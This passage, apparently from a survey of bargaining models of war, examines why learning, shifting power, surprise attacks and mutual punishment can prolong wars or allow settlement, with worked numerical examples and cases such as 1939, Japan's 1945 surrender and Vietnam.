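Langlois and Langlois found in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* that hidden resolve can also produce long wars with fixed demands. This is hard to reconcile with the Coase conjecture, which implies that a war over hidden costs should end almost immediately.

Langlois and Langlois attribute the difference to the lack of turns in their model. Very short turns don't have the same effect, because a party that refuses an offer still loses something while it waits for the next one. Without turns, every type prefers to wait while an offer is rising fast enough, and accepts only once the offer levels off.

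A model without turns seems closer to real wars, since a government can usually accept an offer whenever it likes. But in the model without turns, both sides have private information and both can make offers, while in Powell's and in Fearon and Jin's models only one side has private information and only the other makes offers, so the turns may not be the whole reason for the difference. In any case, Powell's test is less reliable than it first appeared, because a long war could mean either that the parties were uncertain about strength or that each was waiting for the other to give in.

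The lack of serious offers is similarly ambiguous. *Words of War* notes that some modellers treat an extreme demand as roughly equivalent to not negotiating. This makes sense if the other side is sure to refuse, but it doesn't explain why governments only sometimes choose to open talks.

Fearon and Jin argue that their account fits the usual course of wars better than two alternatives. In the first, the parties know each other's strength but fight because the balance of power is about to shift. Fearon and Jin say this implies a fight to the finish, while many wars end in a settlement. In the second, both sides are overconfident, but neither has private information. They should then adjust their demands as each battle brings their estimates closer together, as A and B did after ten battles in the earlier example. Yet leaders often keep the same war aims for long periods, and sometimes raise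 them after a defeat, partly because they fear a concession will look weak.

The argument against overconfidence seems stronger than the argument against shifting power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev showed that a war caused by a commitment problem can end in a settlement if the fighting destroys enough of what the parties could gain by attacking. So hidden strength, hidden resolve, a commitment problem or, as in the 13-year insurgency, a combination of them could have caused a long war with fixed demands and a negotiated ending.

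To tell whether a government was learning during such a war, one would have to look at its private estimates of the enemy's strength. If those estimates changed steadily while its public demands stayed the same, this would support Fearon and Jin's explanation. If they were accurate from the start, the government must have been fighting for some other reason.

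## When learning fails to bring peace

A government's private estimates of its enemy can show whether it was learning, but not always why it kept fighting. Suppose an archive shows that a government's estimates became much more accurate during the first year of a war, and the war went on for another five years. To conclude from this that a lack of information was not what kept the two sides from settling, we would have to assume that more information makes fighting less likely, as Slantchev's principle of convergence would suggest.

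Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, divides this assumption into two claims: that information reduces uncertainty and that less uncertainty makes peace more likely. He accepts that both are true in the very long run but shows that either can fail before then.

### News from the battlefield

Information can increase uncertainty when it surprises a confident party. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of beating a weak B and a 0.6 chance of beating a strong one, and is 75 percent sure that B is weak. They fight a skirmish, which A has the same chance of winning as the war. If A loses, its belief that B is weak drops to 60 percent, so it is less sure which type it faces. If each side's losses from war equal 0.1 of the value of the prize, A does best to demand 0.9 of the prize both before and after the skirmish, and only a weak B accepts that. A's defeat therefore raises the risk of war from 25 to 40 percent.

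The risk can also rise when uncertainty falls. Suppose A has no idea how strong B is and thinks every value of p, its own chance of winning, is equally likely. B knows p. A makes a single demand x, and B fights if p is below x − cB. Call this threshold t. If A raises its demand slightly, it gains a little from every B that still accepts. But a B right at the threshold now fights, and A then loses C, the total cost of war to both sides, compared with settling. At A's best demand these effects balance, so

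1 − F(t) = C × f(t),

where F(t) is the probability that p is below t, and so the risk of war, and f(t) is the density of A's beliefs at t. In other words, the chance of peace is the cost of war multiplied by how thickly A's beliefs are concentrated at the threshold.

At first f is 1 everywhere, so the risk of war is 1 − C. Now suppose A fights a skirmish before making its demand, again winning with probability p. If A loses, f(p) becomes 2(1 − p). The condition becomes (1 − t)² = 2C(1 − t), which gives t = 1 − 2C and a risk of war of 1 − 4C², if C is below one half. If A wins, f(p) becomes 2p, t is √(1 + C²) − C, and the risk of war is t². Either result reduces the variance of A's beliefs by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

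With costs of 0.1 each, so that C = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| What A has seen | A's demand | Risk of war | Risk if A had still demanded 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A defeat | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| A victory | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

After a defeat, A is less uncertain and demands less, yet war is more likely than it was before the skirmish. Fey finds that this happens whenever C is below one quarter. But defeat and victory are equally likely beforehand, so the average risk of war after a skirmish is about 0.76, still lower than the 0.80 before it. By his formulas, the average can rise only if a war would cost the two sides more than about nine tenths of the prize. His result shows that particular pieces of news can make war more likely, but not that information usually does.

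It also doesn't mean that the defeat caused the additional wars. A demands less after losing, so every B with p between 0.6 and 0.8 settles when it would otherwise have fought, and no B that would have settled fights instead. The risk of war is higher after a defeat because strong opponents win more skirmishes. If A had kept demanding 0.90 from the opponents that defeated it, 96 percent of them would have fought. The smaller demand reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

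A victory, however, causes a few wars, because A raises its demand and a B with p between 0.80 and 0.82 now refuses. The effect is larger when war is very costly. If C is 0.8, A starts with a cautious demand that only 4 percent of the opponents it defeats would have refused. After the victory, 23 percent of them refuse the higher demand, slightly more than the 20 percent risk before the skirmish.

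A few more battles may not solve the problem. By Fey's formulas, the risk of war after k defeats in a row is 1 − ((k + 1)C)^(k+1), until (k + 1)C reaches 1 and A gives up almost everything. With C = 0.1, the risk starts at 0.90, rises to 0.97 after three defeats and is still 0.95 after five. It then falls to 0.83 after seven, 0.61 after eight and zero after nine. Such runs aren't very rare when A knows so little at the start. The probability of five defeats in five skirmishes is one sixth.

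Fey also proves that, for any fixed number of signals, if costs are low enough, the risk of war rises after every set of results except an unbroken run of victories. With nine signals, the probability of such a rise is at least 0.9. But the costs may have to be tiny, and if they stay fixed while the signals keep coming, the risk of war goes to zero.

These results also hold if the skirmish affects each side's chance of winning the war. If each defeat reduces the loser's chance by a fifth, bad news still raises the risk of war, but only when C is below 0.2 rather than 0.25. Letting A make an offer before the skirmish doesn't help either, at least when the two sides' costs are equal and small. In equilibrium every type of B refuses that offer, because A would treat any B willing to accept early as one of the weakest and demand more from it.

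So a war that continues after a few informative battles is only weak evidence that hidden strength didn't cause it. The evidence gets stronger with more battles, particularly if fighting causes heavy losses. But in a real war, the opponent's strength may change while A is learning about it, because armies train new soldiers and develop new weapons. The amount of learning that would end the fighting in Fey's model might then not be enough.

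Learning doesn't always change what a party demands, either. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2013), Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay let A reopen a deal after B has accepted it. They find that the outcome is the same as when accepted deals are binding. In the first example with a resolute and an irresolute B, A demanded 0.9 and only an irresolute B accepted, so acceptance revealed B's type. A still has no reason to ask for more, because 0.9 is already the most an irresolute B will concede. In Fearon's 2007 model, by contrast, weak rebels refused offers for fear of revealing their weakness, which is known as the ratchet effect. Fey and colleagues attribute the difference to the battles in Fearon's model, which give the government another source of information whenever there is no deal.

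### Learning that an opponent will become dangerous

In Fey's model, enough learning always ends the risk of war, but only because A can rely on any deal it makes. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines hidden information with a commitment problem caused by shifting power. In its model, learning can prolong a war.

A simplified example shows how this might happen. Suppose fighting to the finish now is worth 0.5 to A. If A makes peace instead, B may grow stronger and then demand new terms. A will end up with 0.6 of the prize if B is the type that stays weak, but only 0.3 if B is the type that grows strong. Peace is better for A as long as it thinks the chance that B will grow strong is below one third.

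If A puts that chance at one quarter, peace is worth 0.525 to A, and A is willing to settle. If fighting and refused offers then raise A's estimate to one half, peace is worth only 0.45, and A prefers to fight on. B might promise to leave A with 0.6 permanently, but nothing would hold B to that promise once B had grown stronger. In a model where only B's strength is hidden, A would respond to the same news by improving its offer.

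Wolford and colleagues report that fighting can resolve uncertainty and thereby cause the war to continue, and that wars can become less likely to end in settlement the longer they last. They also report that a belligerent's war aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in future. In their account, the patterns found in models with only hidden information, or only a commitment problem, should appear only when the other problem is absent.

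In the example, A's aims would grow because it would no longer accept terms that left B free to rebuild, as it would have at first. A might now insist on disarmament, or on removing B's government. This gives another reason, besides the fear of looking weak, why leaders sometimes raise their demands after a defeat. The falling chance of settlement is less distinctive, since it also falls for much of the war in Fearon and Jin's model, where the only problem is hidden information.

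The result about patterns is probably the most troublesome for anyone trying to infer a conflict's cause from how it ended. Many real disputes involve both hidden information and some fear of the future. If the two together produce patterns that neither produces alone, one can't identify a war's cause by checking which simple model it resembles.

If A learned the truth about B and kept fighting, something other than ignorance must explain the later part of the war. In the example, it is the commitment problem. Hidden information may still have played a part in the outbreak, since A was willing to make peace at the start and the two sides might have begun fighting because they disagreed about the terms. Learning could also have made peace easier if B had been the type that stays weak, because it would have lowered A's estimate of B's future strength.

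*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports that commitment problems sharply increased conflict between participants in the laboratory. When power was shifting, private information did not significantly change how often they fought. This fits the idea that removing private information may not help much while a commitment problem remains, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

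A party can also keep fighting because it has learned that victory may be close. In the model by Krainin and colleagues, a government wearing down rebels can become more optimistic that they are about to collapse, even as they hold out. Suppose, for illustration, that the rebels can last at most ten months and that each month is equally likely to be their last. The chance of collapse in the first month is 0.1. If they survive five months, the chance for the sixth is 0.2, and if they survive eight, the chance for the ninth is 0.5.

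In the earlier examples, survival was evidence that B was strong and a reason to offer more. Here it also means that the rebels have less endurance left. An observer who saw the government press on after each failure might think it was ignoring the evidence or had a motive other than winning. Krainin and colleagues think their model helps explain the American experience in Vietnam. They also find that a government may do better, on average, by committing beforehand to continue a war even after it becomes wasteful.

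### Types that refuse the same offers

So far A has learned something important and kept fighting anyway. A can also learn very little from a long war, if what B hides doesn't affect how much B loses by waiting. In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils (2018) study uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other. Wanting to conquer is different from preferring conflict, because conquest is something a side gains by fighting.

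If A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, hiding how badly B wants conquest is mathematically equivalent to hiding the chance of victory. The two differ when A and B bargain while fighting. In Powell's model, A can screen for resolve because waiting hurts an irresolute B more than a resolute one. In Spaniel and Bils's model, delay hurts B equally whether or not it badly wants conquest. A therefore can't make waiting less attractive to one type than to the other, and the types never separate completely.

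Wars then last longer, and the extra fighting benefits nobody. Spaniel and Bils suggest that this may help explain why wars over territory differ from other wars, and civil wars from wars between states. Their result also gives historians reason to doubt that two sides that fought for years must have learned all there was to learn. After years of battles, A may have an excellent estimate of the strength of B's army but still not know how much of A's territory B wants, and that hidden information may be why A keeps fighting.

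### Learning one's own strength

In most of these models, B knows its own strength from the start. Real governments often have to find out theirs through secret exercises, weapons tests or studies of public opinion. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites an account that one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to judge how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. In the paper's model, B can spend resources to learn its own strength before A makes a single offer, and A doesn't see whether B has done so.

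Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value between 0.35 and 0.65, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth between 0.25 and 0.55 to B, and 0.4 on average. If B doesn't know its strength, it will accept as little as 0.4, so A would like to offer that. But an offer of 0.4 also gives B the strongest reason to investigate, because B would be indifferent between accepting and fighting, and almost anything it learned could affect its decision. B could safely accept a much better offer without checking.

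B would gain 0.0375 on average by learning its own strength if it expected A to offer 0.4. If A were certain that B had learned its strength, A would offer 0.45 to reduce the risk of war, and B would gain only about 0.017 by learning. The outcome therefore depends on how much B must give up to learn.

If learning what war is worth costs B more than 0.0375, B doesn't learn it. A offers 0.4, B accepts, and there is no war. If learning costs less than 0.017, B always learns. A offers 0.45, and B fights if war is worth more than that, which happens one third of the time.

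Between these costs, B can't follow a predictable policy. If A expected B to remain ignorant, A would offer 0.4 and B would gain by learning. If A expected B to learn, A would offer 0.45 and learning would not be worth the cost. So B learns with some probability, and A offers between 0.4 and 0.45. As the cost of learning approaches 0.0375, the probability that B learns falls to 86 percent, but A's offer also falls towards 0.4, which an informed B refuses half the time. The risk of war rises to almost 43 percent, then drops to zero once the cost is too high for B to learn. Gibilisco and colleagues find that, in general, the risk is highest at moderate learning costs, even though B learns less often than at low costs.

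War can also happen because B did not learn, if A is more uncertain about B's strength. Suppose B's chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Raising the offer then does less to increase the chance that an informed B accepts, so A's best offer to an informed B is only 0.3. A third of informed opponents find that they are weak enough to accept it. An uninformed B always refuses, because it expects 0.4 from fighting. When learning lowers B's payoff by slightly more than 0.033, B learns 96 percent of the time and A nearly always offers 0.3. The two sides occasionally fight because B has not investigated and A makes it an offer meant for an informed opponent. Gibilisco and colleagues call such a war accidental.

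This also means that greater initial uncertainty can reduce the risk of war, by giving B more reason to find out when it should accept a poor offer. In their model, this happens only when the uncertainty is large, learning costs are moderate, and what B might learn is more about its own costs than the balance of strength. If B can learn only about relative strength, greater uncertainty never makes war less likely.

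"They learned and kept fighting" therefore doesn't specify who learned what. In the narrower example, war occurs only if B has studied its own forces. A never saw the study, so B's learning created the private information over which they fought. A historian who found the study might see that B was well informed and wrongly conclude that information was not the problem.

In other settings, knowing more about oneself can make peace more likely. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies a crisis in which two parties can only concede or hold out while the risk of a disaster grows. The first to concede gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus a benefit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both get nothing if the disaster comes first. The chance that one of them concedes in time is 0.80 if neither knows how large its own benefit would be, and 0.87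 if each knows its own benefit but not the other's. A party that finds it has little to gain gives up sooner, and one concession ends the crisis.

Sorokin and Winter prove that if two parties start in the same position, any equal improvement in their knowledge of their own stakes makes disaster less likely. A small improvement for only one of them reduces the risk by half as much. But if one party already knows more about its own stakes than the other does, a further improvement on one side can make disaster more likely. Their model has no offers, so neither party can respond to the other's learning by offering less. This may partly explain why their results are more favourable than those of Gibilisco and colleagues.

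## Why parties who know each other's strength may still fight

Fearon wrote in 2004 that after a few years of insurgency, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell, citing these figures from Fearon, argued that hidden information is often a poor explanation for long wars. Fearon and Jin have since shown that hidden strength can keep a war going for years, so the figures alone are weak evidence for Powell's argument. But they raise the question of whether two parties with nothing left to learn about each other would ever fight.

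Parties who know each other's strength would not fight if hidden information were the only obstacle to a deal. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.8 to A and nothing to B, so B does better to concede 0.8 and keep 0.2. In models of this kind, a fully informed party always prefers to concede enough to prevent war, however much that is.

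Powell thought this was a strange account of 1939. Britain and France had made larger and larger concessions to Hitler, partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. If ignorance had been the only problem, they should have offered him enough once they found out. Instead, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more confident that they knew what he wanted and less willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

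Hitler was uncertain about Britain too. On 25 August he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell accepts that better information might have changed the timing of the war. But Hitler attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, when it was plainly standing firm, and Powell concludes that the two countries would have fought eventually even if each had known everything about the other. This is a judgement about events that never happened, and it doesn't explain what ruled out a deal. Hitler's belief that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, which he described to his commanders in 1937, may be part of the explanation.

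### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, such as two years' revenue from a province. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes. A has a 0.8 chance of winning today but only a 0.3 chance tomorrow, because B's army is growing. War costs each side 0.1 in total, whenever they fight it. Both sides know all of this.

War today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. That adds up to 1.8 out of a possible 2, so some deals are better for both. For example, B could let A have all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, which would give A 1.6 and B 0.4.

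But tomorrow B will be able to get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will leave A no more than 0.4. The most B can credibly offer for peace today is all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, which is worth 1.4 to A. A expects 1.5 from war, so it attacks.

Powell gives a general condition for this. Let WA and WB be what A and B can each get by fighting today, let W′B be what B will be able to get by fighting tomorrow, and let V be the total value of the prizes. B can't credibly offer A more than V − W′B. A prefers war if WA is larger than that, and subtracting WB from both sides and rearranging gives

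W′B − WB > V − (WA + WB).

The left side is the growth in B's power, measured by what B can get from a war. The right side is what the two of them would save by not fighting today. In the example, B's power grows by 0.3, and peace would save 0.2. Powell found that the same condition explains why bargaining fails in models of coups and civil wars, and even in a model of politicians who make a policy hard to run so that their successors can't easily change it. In the longer conflicts he considers, W′B also has to be discounted because it lies in the future.

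Both the size and the speed of the shift matter. If A's chance fell only to 0.5 by tomorrow, B could credibly leave A 0.6 of tomorrow's prize, and peace would be worth up to 1.6 to A. So A might accept a decline spread over several days, with the terms changing a little each day, but not the same decline overnight. In a version where the prize recurs forever and both sides care enough about the future, war is certain if A's chance falls in a single period by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, this threshold is 0.25.

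Disclosure doesn't help here. B could open its barracks to A's inspectors, but A already knows that B will be strong tomorrow. B could sincerely intend to hand over 0.6 tomorrow, and A could know that too, but when the time came B would gain by keeping more. Nor does A have to think that B loves war. The more fully A understands B's position, the more certain it is that B's promise is worth nothing. (If A had underestimated B's growth, learning the truth could even start the war, as in the model by Wolford and colleagues.)

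Something has to change what B can get tomorrow, or how much A would gain by attacking first. The shift might not happen, for example, if A destroys the arms factories that B's growth depends on or an outside power limits the size of B's army. A doesn't have to conquer B, because if A's chance of winning tomorrow were at least 0.4, B could leave A 0.5 of tomorrow's prize, and peace would be worth as much to A as war.

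The fighting can also stop because the shift is over. Suppose today's battles are indecisive and B reaches its full strength. A now has a 0.3 chance of winning whether it fights at once or waits, so it has no reason to hurry. Any settlement that gives A between 0.2 and 0.4 of tomorrow's prize leaves both better off than fighting on.

The shift can also stop causing war if B still grows just as strong but A no longer gains enough by preventing it. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, fighting today would be worth 1.4 to A. B would get only 0.5 by fighting tomorrow, so it could credibly leave A the other 0.5. Peace would then be worth 1.5 to A, so A would prefer it.

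### Surprise attacks, mountain passes and leaders who might lose office

In the example, B grows stronger whatever the parties do. Powell argues that the same condition also applies when the parties' own decisions shift the balance of power.

The advantage of surprise is one reason parties who know each other's strength may still fight. Suppose a prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 to A (0.75 − 0.1) and 0.45 to B (0.55 − 0.1), and each would rather attack than accept less. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth, so no division keeps both of them from attacking. This happens because attacking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 the two sides together would lose by fighting.

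A concession can also shift power if the parties are bargaining over something of military value, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon showed in 1996 that the parties don't fight if each small piece of territory adds only a little to its holder's power. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side gives in each time, even though this leads to more demands, because it never does better by fighting. For a war to start, some concession has to cause a jump in power, as when a single mountain pass changes the military balance.

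Powell found that how large the jump must be depends on who sets the terms. If the side giving up the pass makes the offers, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), which again is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If the side demanding the pass makes the offers, any jump can cause a war, provided both sides are patient enough. Mountain ranges and rivers are common, so who makes the offers greatly affects how often one should expect such wars.

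Two countries can also go to war because of a commitment problem inside one of them. Suppose A's leaders have a 0.5 chance of staying in power after a peaceful settlement and a 0.9 chance after a victory. Whoever is in power gets 80 percent of what A has, and the domestic opposition gets 20 percent. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.355 to the leaders. A peaceful share x is worth only 0.5x to them, so they will refuse anything below 0.71, but B would rather fight than concede more than 0.68.

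If A were a single person, it would accept as little as 0.48. The opposition also loses from the war, and could avoid it by promising to look after the leaders if they lost office. But once in power, the opposition would have no reason to keep this promise.

Powell describes another case, in which power doesn't have to shift. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but not the cost of the armies that keep the peace. If war would destroy 10 percent of two countries' resources, and deterring each other takes 15 percent of them every year, at least one country will prefer to fight if it is patient enough, because it can stop paying for its defence if it wins. Eisenhower considered this argument in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He seems to have thought that the United States could deter an attack, but he wrote to his secretary of state that if the expense continued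 indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

Even when a prize can't be divided, there may be a peaceful option that both sides prefer to war. Two claimants to a throne, A and B, could draw lots, with A's chance of winning set at 0.6, the same as in a war. If fighting would leave each of them worse off by a tenth of the throne's value, both would expect to do better by drawing lots. But whoever lost the draw might then fight anyway.

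### How destruction can make peace possible

In many of these models, a war is a single lottery that eliminates one side. Leventoğlu and Slantchev objected that such models fail their test of coherence because they don't explain how fighting short of conquest could remove a commitment problem. The political scientist Erik Gartzke had concluded in 1999 that any account of war between rational parties needs hidden information.

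Leventoğlu and Slantchev answered with a model in which fighting makes a surprise attack less attractive. In their worked example, two equally strong sides each have 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12. In each round, they can agree on how to divide everything, including their own resources. Then both decide at the same time whether to attack. If neither attacks, the war ends. If at least one does, they fight a battle that uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and has a 0.18 chance of destroying one side, in which case the other takes everything left. The two sides share this risk equally if both attack, but if only one does, the side taken by surprise bears all of it.

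An agreement therefore holds only if each side prefers its share to what it would get by signing and then attacking immediately. The table shows this comparison at different points in the war, assuming the two sides would divide what is left equally.

| Battles already fought | Each side's half of what is left | Value of a surprise attack | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 37.3 | They fight |
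| 11 | 25.0 | 28.3 | They fight |
| 12 | 24.0 | 23.97 | They can make peace |
| 13 | 23.0 | 23.1 | They fight |
| 18 | 18.0 | 20.1 | They fight |
| 19 | 17.0 | 16.8 | They can make peace |
| 23 | 13.0 | 12.7 | They can make peace |

After 11 battles, 50 units are left. If A and B make peace now, each gets 25. If A instead attacks by surprise, the battle destroys 2 units, and A has a 0.18 chance of taking the remaining 48. If the attack fails to destroy B, they can make peace in the next round with 24 each. Attacking is therefore worth an average of 0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3 units to A, which is more than the 25 from peace, so A will want to attack, and so will B.

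One battle later, a failed attack leaves the attacker much worse off, because the two sides would then have to fight six more battles before the next chance of peace. That outcome is worth about 19.1 to each side. Attacking is now worth 0.18 × 46 + 0.82 × 19.1, or just under 24, so peace holds. If they miss this opportunity, the next ones come after 19, 23, 26 and 28 battles. The opportunities get closer together as the two sides run out of resources, because a surprise attack can win less and less.

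Both sides would like to deter attacks by threatening to fight to the finish. If such threats were believable, the two sides could make peace after only five battles. But each knows that the other will want to settle after 12, so a threat to go on beyond that point is empty. Leventoğlu and Slantchev exclude threats that both sides would prefer to drop when the time came to carry them out. The war therefore lasts longer because both sides want to end it as soon as they can.

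By the time they settle, each side has spent 12 units and ends up with 24. Each would have been better off giving up the whole prize at the start and keeping its 30, if the other side had then left it alone. Yet neither made a mistake, because at the start the war was worth about 31 to each side, since it might have ended with one of them taking everything. If they had started with 35 units each, they would have fought 17 battles before settling.

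In this example, however, both sides survive 12 battles only 9 percent of the time, since 0.82 multiplied by itself 12 times is 0.09. One side collapses first in the other 91 percent of wars, even though the model is meant to explain why most wars end short of total victory. Two sides with 19 units each could settle after just one battle, and 82 percent of their wars would end by agreement. But if the prize is large enough, the two sides fight until one of them is finished. The model therefore shows that destruction can resolve a commitment problem, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

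It also matters how decisive surprise is. The surprise attack on Pearl Harbor didn't decide the war in the Pacific, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev assume only that surprise can decide a single engagement, and that such an engagement sometimes ends the war. Their example is the Spartan destruction of the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, which ended the Peloponnesian War.

They expect their argument to apply to other kinds of shifting power, and it holds in the two-day example. Suppose earlier fighting had reduced each day's prize from 1 to 0.6, while each side would still lose 0.1 in a war to the finish. Attacking today would be worth 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.86 to A. Tomorrow, B could get 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.32 by fighting, so it could credibly promise to leave A the remaining 0.28. If A also received all of today's prize, peace would be worth 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88 to it, and it would accept. A would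 no longer gain by attacking to stop B's growth, even though B is growing as fast as before.

### Fighting on a schedule

So far, each side has fought because it might win something by force. In the model in Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003), neither side can conquer the other, fighting only harms both, and both sides know everything about each other. They can still fight for a long time before settling.

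The idea came from research on strikes. In 1991 the economists Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer published a model in which a fully informed firm and union bargain over wages, and the union can strike whenever they fail to agree. They showed that the union might strike before reaching an agreement even if neither side had anything to find out. Economists had usually explained strikes by hidden information, such as the firm's true profits. In Fernandez and Glazer's model only the union can hurt the other side, whereas in Slantchev's both sides can.

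The argument depends on multiple equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each party, where neither party would gain by changing only its own plan. Suppose A and B split an income of 1 a month equally, and take turns, one each month, proposing a permanent division. If the other refuses, each decides whether to attack that month. If either attacks, neither receives any income that month. Both value next month's income at 99 percent of this month's.

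One equilibrium is peaceful. If both expect the equal division to last, neither gains by attacking or by asking for more.

In another equilibrium, both sides expect B to attack for a month whenever A refuses an offer from B, and expect peace whenever B refuses an offer from A. If A holds out for better terms, it gets half the income in one month and nothing in the next, which averages about a quarter. A will therefore accept a permanent share of about 0.25 and leave B with 0.75. Attacking also costs B a month's income, but B is willing to do it because otherwise both would return to the equal division and B would lose its chance of getting 0.75. With the roles reversed, B gets 0.25.

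These two bad settlements make a long war possible. Suppose both sides plan to demand everything and attack every month for five years, and then to divide the income equally. If either side makes a serious offer or stops attacking before then, they switch at once to the settlement that gives that side 0.25. At the start of the war, five years of nothing followed by half the income forever is worth as much as a steady income of 0.99⁶⁰ × 0.5 = 0.27 a month. This is more than 0.25, so neither side stops early, although both would have been better off dividing the income equally from the start.

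With these numbers, such a war could last up to 68 months. The limit is lower if the final division is less equal, because the side with the smaller share has less to wait for. A side that expected a share of only 0.3 would keep to the plan for at most about a year and a half. Within these limits, the model doesn't determine how long the war lasts or what the terms are.

More frequent offers don't end the war any sooner. They did when B was hiding only its costs, because A couldn't stop itself from improving its offer. But here an early offer makes things worse for the side that makes it, whether offers come daily or monthly. More frequent offers also shorten each round of fighting, so a party loses less by refusing any one offer.

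Slantchev uses the model to separate a party's ability to bear costs from its ability to impose them. Suppose A's attacks could cut B's income to 0.3 a month but no lower, instead of to zero. B would then average about 0.4 by holding out, so A could never get more than 0.6. Even if A were willing to suffer a great deal, it wouldn't get better terms unless it could also make B suffer.

He suggests that this is why France surrendered in 1940 after about 90,000 deaths, when it had fought on in 1916 despite some 400,000 casualties at Verdun alone. In 1940 the German army had destroyed France's ability to do it much more harm. But France could still have continued the war from Algiers, and he thinks this was enough to win one concession, a German promise not to use the French fleet.

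### Corrections and doubts

*On The Power to Hurt*, a comment on Slantchev's article, appeared in *Economics Bulletin* in 2005. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, Houba and Wen (2006) showed that one of Slantchev's claims is wrong when one party is more patient than the other. He had given a formula for the worst settlement that the less patient party might have to accept, but they found that that party could do even worse.

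In one example, A values the next period's income at only 80 percent of this period's. Slantchev's formula puts A's worst share at 0.28, but if B values the next period's income at 95 percent of this period's, A may have to settle for 0.14. Because A cares more than B about getting income soon, both can gain if A keeps its present income for a while and then accepts terms that favour B. This arrangement can be worth more to the two of them than any division they could agree on today, a possibility that earlier work had overlooked. The prospect of it makes waiting more attractive to B, so A has to concede more to get an agreement now.

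Fernandez and Glazer's model had needed a similar correction. In 1995 the economist Wilko Bolt showed that what they called the firm's worst equilibrium isn't an equilibrium if the firm is less patient than the union.

Neither correction affects the main result. Houba and Wen accept that there are several equilibria when both parties are patient enough, and that some are worse for one side than others. If anything, their correction strengthens Slantchev's argument, because a party facing a worse possible settlement will put up with a longer war to avoid it. In the five-year example, the two sides are equally patient, so the mistake doesn't arise.

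It is harder to explain why anyone would follow such a plan. Immediate peace with an equal division is also an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it. Powell considers such explanations weak unless they give a convincing reason why the parties would end up in the worse equilibrium. The five-year war would also fail the standard that Slantchev himself later adopted with Leventoğlu, which rules out plans that both sides would prefer to replace.

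The threat behind the war meets that standard better. Once A faces a settlement that gives it 0.25, B doesn't want to renegotiate, because B gets 0.75. So A has good reason to fear making the first move. But this doesn't explain why the two sides don't abandon the schedule together. Perhaps they can't, because suggesting it would mean making the early offer that both have learned to punish. If so, a mediator might end the war by persuading them to stop on the same day, without telling either side anything new.

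### Settling without having learned

In the five-year war, A and B learn nothing new about each other's strength or resolve. They refuse 60 offers, none of them serious, and then accept a division that was available all along.

The sides in the surprise-attack model learn how the war goes as they fight, because they can't know in advance whether one of them will collapse in the third battle or the tenth. But they learn nothing about what type of opponent they face. Before the first battle, both could have worked out that they would stop if they were still standing after the twelfth. Similarly, in the two-day example, A might stop fighting because it had burned down B's arms factories, but it always knew what those factories could produce.

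Real wars are harder to classify, including the two that Slantchev examines most closely. In the summer of 1945, Japan still had more than two million men under arms. Its military leaders didn't expect to win, but they hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion force that the Allies would offer better terms. On 9 August the Soviet Union declared war and quickly broke the Japanese army in Manchuria, supposedly Japan's best. When the prime minister heard how weak that army was, he said the game was up. Slantchev thinks this did more to bring about the surrender than the atomic bombs.

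If Slantchev is right, Japan's leaders gave up because they could no longer hurt the enemy enough to improve their terms. But they had to learn this, whereas in his model both sides know from the start how much damage each can do. He admits that the model can't explain why Japan's leaders changed their minds. Japan's surrender supports his view that the ability to cause harm is a source of bargaining power, but it is also a fairly clear case of a war that ended because one side discovered how weak it was.

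The Vietnam War is a better example. During Lyndon Johnson's presidency neither side made much effort to negotiate, and each believed that if it stopped fighting first, the other would gain an advantage in the talks. It also isn't obvious that either side was ignorant of the other's plans. An American report of 1967 concluded that North Vietnam was keeping its losses low enough to bear indefinitely, while drawing in more American troops until the public at home rejected the war. The report described North Vietnam's strategy well, yet the United States did not sign a peace agreement until 1973.

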